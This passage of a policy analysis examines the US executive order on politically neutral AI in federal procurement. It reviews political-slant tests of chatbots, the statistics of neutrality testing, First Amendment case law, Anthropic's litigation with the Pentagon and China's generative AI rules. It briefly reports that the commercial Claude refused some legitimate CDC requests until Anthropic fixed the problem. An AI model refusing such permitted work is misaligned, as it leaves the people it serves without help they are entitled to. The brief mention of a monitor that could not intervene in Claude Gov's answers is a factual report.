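In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of their slant. Nearly all the models seemed left-leaning to users, including many Democrats. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as leaning left. Users rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and xAI's as the second most. On average, they could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users noticed less slant.

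A survey of this kind removes the developer's control over grading, and agreement across parties is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But it measures only perception, and Hall told Harrison that people may consider a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. The researchers reduced this problem by focusing on disputes about values. Hall also said that surveys this large cost too much to repeat regularly, which makes them hard to require in a contract.

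In June 2026 the Washington Post reused those questions on newer models, asking for answers of no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers and only the right-leaning side once. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, which Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

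The results look very different side by side:

| Company | Anthropic's even-handedness score, 2025 | Users' perception, 2025 | Left-only answers in the Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | Close to neutral | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | Second most left-leaning | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | Left-leaning | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | Most left-leaning | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | Close to neutral | 70% |

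Changes to the companies' models between tests may explain some of the disagreement, but xAI's row suggests a more important reason, which is that the tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly asked models to help each side, while the Post asked open questions and checked which side the model presented unprompted. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favor one when answering an open question, so Grok could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. The Post's test is closer to what the Energy Department regulates, which is a model's default behavior. Anthropic's would catch a model that helps one side more than the other, and an agency may care about both kinds of bias.

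OpenAI and Google told the Post they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that 30-word answers do not reflect normal use. A critic on the forum LessWrong then tested that objection. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the critic got results similar to the Post's under the same instructions, then removed them in stages:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
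|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. The filter is sensible, but another tester could defend a different threshold. A one-line instruction about length can also change a model's results considerably, which matters for any agency that configures a chatbot to give short answers.

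The critic did not clear GPT-5.5 of slant. When AI graders looked for a preference between the two sides, and not merely for the presence of both, they found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the final condition. The figure for Claude was 29.5%. So the same GPT-5.5 answers look fairly balanced to a tester who wants equal space and mostly slanted to one who wants the model not to take sides. (The graders here were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the critic checked samples by hand.)

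Two other tests show that the setting matters. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how Danish researchers asked models to take positions on statements from questionnaires for election candidates. They also concluded that the models were biased, but they measured them against Danish politics, where the center is different. The company Vetto tested five models under sustained political persuasion, and Grok 4.3 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last. This is only one company's benchmark, but it suggests that a model can give a balanced first reply and then drift as the user keeps pushing.

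None of these tests scored models against the order's two principles, so a good score on any of them would not establish compliance. An agency can still borrow their methods.

### How one result could go either way

The benefits agency from the earlier example could test its public chatbot by sending it 100 requests from a left-leaning point of view and 100 matching requests from a right-leaning one. If a grader decided that the chatbot helped fully with 90 of the first group and 80 of the second, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

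Some of that gap could be luck. If the agency treats the two groups as independent samples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or 5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9.8 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 19.8. The agency has just enough evidence to report a slant, and small changes would remove it:

| Change to the test | Gap | 95% range |
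|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0.2 to 19.8 |
| The grader upgrades one right-leaning answer to full help | 9 points | −0.7 to 18.7 |
| The agency drops five pairs because the right-leaning request asserted something false, and the chatbot had helped fully only with the left-leaning one | 5.3 points | −4.3 to 14.8 |
| The agency drops one topic of ten, on which the chatbot had helped fully with nine left-leaning requests and no right-leaning ones | 1.1 points | −7.9 to 10.1 |

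If the range includes zero, the agency can't rule out that the chatbot treats both sides equally. But not every change to the test is legitimate. If a chatbot failed every right-leaning request on one topic, dropping that topic would hide a real fault that the agency would want to know about. It is harder to decide whether to drop requests based on false claims, since a chatbot that corrects a false claim is doing what truth-seeking requires.

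The calculation also ignores the pairing. If the chatbot fell short on both sides of the same ten pairs, and on the right-leaning side alone in ten more, the range narrows to between 4.1 and 15.9 points, which is much stronger evidence of slant. If it never fell short on both sides of the same pair, the range widens to between −0.6 and 20.6. An agency that reports only the totals, 90 and 80, omits the information needed to tell these cases apart. None of these margins accounts for the possibility that the agency chose unrepresentative topics.

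### What a buyer can defensibly require

The buyer should first define neutrality to suit the tool's job. For the benefits chatbot, that might mean equal help for people who support and oppose stricter eligibility rules, plus accurate answers about what the rules are. A tool that drafts policy briefings needs a separate check on open questions, because it may help both sides equally on request but still favor one side in the arguments it volunteers. The contract should also specify how to treat requests that contain false claims, so that the vendor knows whether correcting them counts against it.

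The next step is to publish the test set, the grading instructions and the name of the grader, so that a vendor can reproduce a bad result or show what is wrong with it. The agency can add unpublished questions written by the same method. People with different politics should check a sample of the grades, particularly if the grader is an AI model from the same developer as the model being tested. The agency should test the finished chatbot with its real system prompt and length limits, because a score for the underlying model may not apply to the chatbot.

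The agency also needs to set a tolerance and ask enough questions to apply it. Suppose the contract allows a gap of 5 points, and the chatbot fails only if the whole 95% range is above 5. The 10-point gap from 100 pairs would be inconclusive. With 1,000 pairs and the same rates of help, the margin shrinks to about 3.1 points, the range is 6.9 to 13.1, and the chatbot fails. The 5-point tolerance is a policy choice that can't be derived from statistics, and the agency should make it before seeing any results.

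The contract should require a new test whenever the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the filters. The Energy Department's yearly re-verification could miss several updates. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each test should ask every question several times, as the Post did when it asked each one five times.

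## Whether the order is lawful, and the comparison with China

A vendor that lost a federal sale because its model failed a neutrality test could claim that the order violates its First Amendment right to free speech. A challenge to the whole order would probably fail, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. The vendor would have a better chance if an agency rejected its model for favoring one side's opinions while accepting models that favored the other's, or if the agency made the vendor change the model it sells to the public.

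### Who could sue

Nobody appears to have sued over the order by early December 2026, although critics called for a challenge from the start. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to fight it, according to *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. Tech Policy Press's *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* predicted First Amendment claims, particularly if agencies penalized developers for including scientifically valid content.

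To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the government caused and a judge can remedy. A vendor that lost a contract, or paid to alter a model to keep one, could probably show this, but an advocacy group that merely dislikes the policy could not. Trump also wrote that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so Public Citizen could not have used it to make a judge bar Grok. A vendor could still argue that the order is unconstitutional.

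The companies best placed to sue have little reason to. Suing would antagonize a large customer over a requirement that no agency has publicly enforced and that GSA has mostly dropped from its own clause. A judge might also find the suit premature.

### Is a model's output speech?

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to correct what it considers an ideological imbalance. The Court sent both cases back without a final decision on whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

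An AI developer can argue that it makes similar choices when it selects training data and writes rules for its model's answers. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's model Claude, describes how the company trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles. These principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom, look much like an editorial policy.

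But a developer does not choose each answer, and often cannot predict it. The majority in *Moody* left open whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death.

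Judgments that a developer builds in intentionally are the easiest to defend as speech. An unintended slant is harder to describe as the company's message, so a vendor penalized for one under the Energy Department's clause might have a strong complaint about fairness but a weaker one under the First Amendment.

### Choosing a product or punishing a speaker

Even if a model's output is speech, the government does not have to buy it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning clinics on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion within the funded program. The clinics could still offer that counseling separately, with other money. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court let Congress tell the endowment to consider decency and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it awarded grants. The majority added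 that it would face a different case if officials used grants to penalize disfavored viewpoints.

Both cases concerned funding, and the government's position is arguably stronger when it buys a tool for its own use. The benefits agency in the earlier example uses its chatbot to inform the public on its behalf. It can require the chatbot not to argue about welfare policy, just as it can require this of an employee who answers the phone.

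Two Supreme Court decisions from 1996 limit this freedom. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas county ended a trash hauler's contract after he criticized its board. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city dropped a towing company whose owner had supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. In *Umbehr*, however, it left open whether this protection covers bidders with no existing government business, so an AI company new to government work would have less precedent to rely on than OpenAI or Google.

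*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerns unconstitutional conditions, the doctrine that government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. Congress had required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that the government may define what its money pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the program.

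Under these cases, an agency can specify how its own chatbot answers, but it has much less freedom to reject a vendor because of an executive's political views or to demand that the vendor's public chatbot also avoid DEI.

### Can a vendor sell the government a separate version?

Much of the constitutional argument depends on whether a vendor can keep its government work separate from the rest, as the clinics in *Rust* could. A vendor that can do this can sell to the government without changing its public model, but one that can't would have to change the answers that everyone receives.

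The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expected the order's effects to spread beyond government. It gave the example of a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change and gets much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee reviewing grant applications.

Anthropic's experience shows that a developer can keep separate government and commercial versions of its models, at least if it is large. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov had looser usage restrictions than the commercial version and a monitoring system that could not intervene in its answers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version and found that it refused some requests.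 Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

A vendor may not need a separate model. Westwood and colleagues found that users noticed less slant when researchers instructed models to be neutral, and a vendor can add that instruction to the system prompt of its government product. A reseller has fewer options if the slant comes from training that only the developer can change.

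The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether a separate configuration is enough. Trump told agencies to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the principles, and an official could read "developed" to include how a model used by both the government and the public was trained. A court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the phrase to cover only the product the agency buys. A company that changes its public model only because one version is cheaper to maintain would probably have a weak claim, since the government could call that a business decision.

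### The main objections and the replies

Critics' first complaint is viewpoint discrimination, which means the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion it expresses. In an article republished by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain, a vice president at CDT, argued that the order is not neutral because Trump ruled out left-leaning concepts but no right-leaning ones. FIRE, a free speech organization, explains that viewpoint discrimination can also occur when the government grants benefits. It compares a viewpoint condition to a state offering a tax exemption only to Democrats.

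The government can reply that DEI is only an example and that OMB left it out of its memo. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, said the intended standard was that vendors not sacrifice accuracy to ideological bias. But he also told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A vendor would quote that remark, and it would help most if the vendor could also show that an agency had accepted a comparable right-leaning slant from a competitor.

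Markey and Jain also raised the concern that the government is compelling speech by dictating what private companies express. The order is less intrusive than the law in *Alliance for Open Society* because no company has to declare that it opposes DEI. A vendor can decline to sell to the government, or it can keep some built-in judgments if it discloses them. This defense is weaker for the Energy Department's clause, which omits the disclosure exception.

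A third complaint is vagueness. CDT, EFF and their allies argued that words such as "objectivity" give vendors little guidance on what they must do. Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, said things get "hairy" once the government decides what such principles mean in practice, according to R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*.

Courts tolerate more vagueness when the government spends money than when it punishes people, as the majority in *Finley* said about arts grants. In *National Urban League v. Trump*, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., found in 2025 that vagueness and viewpoint claims against Trump's broader DEI orders were unlikely to succeed. The government cited that ruling elsewhere in its *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). Vagueness would matter more if an agency tried to debar a vendor or sue it for fraud, because the vendor would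 face a penalty as well as a lost sale.

The broadest objection is that the government is using its purchasing power to achieve indirectly what it could not order. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC saw a concerted effort to make AI companies serve the administration's political goals, citing both the order and the treatment of Anthropic. R Street, a free-market think tank, replied that the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it does not directly regulate how companies make or use LLMs. MLex, a regulatory news service, judged that broad procurement authority may still let the government influence AI companies' protected speech.

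R Street's point is a good answer to a challenge to the order's text, but it does not settle a case where officials use that text to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Umbehr's contract shows that a purchasing decision can be retaliation.

### Anthropic's suits

The Anthropic dispute began over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded a contract term allowing all lawful uses. On February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it and designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed about why the government had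 acted.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while receiving security clearances and praise, and the Pentagon complained in its own memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government normally gets some leeway in managing its contractors, but Lin held that a ban across all agencies, combined with a boycott by defense contractors, was an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win even with that leeway. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

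The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, despite years of such advocacy, and acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not address the free speech question.

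Both rulings remain in effect for now because they concern different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute before her, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

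Neither court considered the "woke AI" order. Lin's reasoning would help a vendor excluded for its public statements, especially if officials also attacked its politics. It would help much less if an agency tested a vendor's model, found it slanted and bought a different model.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government could argue that a vendor excluded for rejecting a neutrality term lost business over a contract, not over speech. That would leave open whether the term is constitutional. The groups in *Alliance for Open Society* also risked losing money only because they rejected a funding condition, and they won because the condition was unlawful. A neutrality term also concerns the opinions in a model's answers, while the Pentagon's term concerned what the military could do with Claude. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) raised unconstitutional conditions in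 a brief supporting Anthropic, but the majority decided the free speech claim as one of retaliation.

The ruling could also matter to vendors because the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of how it shapes its model, even if its motives are good. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warned that this could turn ordinary contract restrictions into grounds for exclusion. An agency would still have to show a national security risk, which a political slant alone would rarely create.

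Dean Ball, a White House AI adviser when Trump signed the order, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had written about its legality, both joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Rozenshtein's article, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), asked whether the order was a valid use of procurement power or a First Amendment violation. Someone could support Anthropic and still think the order lawful, because a buyer's right to choose its supplier does not include a right to stop others from dealing with a company it rejects.

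### The Maryland ruling

In October 2026 a federal judge in Maryland declined to block a different Trump order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The judge found that the challengers had not shown that the order likely violates free speech rights, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*.

The ruling suggests that a contract condition is not automatically unconstitutional because it mentions DEI. But it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and the order it concerns targets discriminatory activities. Companies have no First Amendment right to discriminate illegally in hiring. But a model that explains systemic racism to a user produces words about a political subject, so the government would need a different justification for restricting it, most likely the government's freedom to choose its own tools.

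### How China regulates the same thing

When the order came out, WCCB Charlotte, a North Carolina television station, carried a story that described it as mimicking China's efforts to make AI reflect the ruling party's values. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, made the same comparison in the story but called Trump's method softer. Neil Chilson rejected the comparison, arguing that the order does not require or forbid particular outputs.

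China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate prohibited content, including content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. The Measures also prohibit discrimination and require providers to improve accuracy, so they combine political censorship with aims that many governments share.

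A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering them. When the provider tests a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions sampled from the first bank and no more than 15 of 300 from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

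| | US order | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Companies that sell LLMs to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| **Approval before release** | None; agencies check a model before buying it | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion |
| **Named content** | "Ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Core socialist values, plus a list of banned content |
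| **Testing** | No common test or pass mark | Question banks with minimum pass rates |
| **Penalties** | Withheld payment, loss of the contract, removal costs | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws, possible prosecution |
| **Courts** | A vendor can challenge both an agency's decision and the order | A company can contest a penalty but can't have a court strike down the Measures |

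The comparison with China holds in one important respect, because both governments have named ideas they do not want AI models to promote, in terms broad enough that a cautious company may avoid more than it has to. Chilson is right that the order bans no specific answer, but developers can still infer from the phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" which answers are likely to cause trouble.

The comparison with China fails because the order is less coercive. An American company can ignore it, give up federal sales and still offer the public a model with any politics it likes, a choice not open to a Chinese company that wants to serve the public. Chinese courts also operate under Communist Party leadership, whereas Lin ruled for Anthropic against the president and a cabinet secretary within six months of their actions, though her judgment may be overturned on appeal.

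China's tests are more precise than any that American agencies have adopted, so a company can more easily tell whether it has passed. They are still not neutral, because they measure conformity to values the state has chosen. If US agencies adopted a common pass mark, vendors would be more certain whether they complied, but whoever wrote the questions would have more influence over how models discuss politics.

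The two sets of rules could also conflict. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, as Chinese censors would want, would have difficulty meeting the order's truth-seeking principle. OMB also lets agencies ask whether a vendor changed its model to satisfy another government. A developer selling in both countries would almost certainly need two versions.
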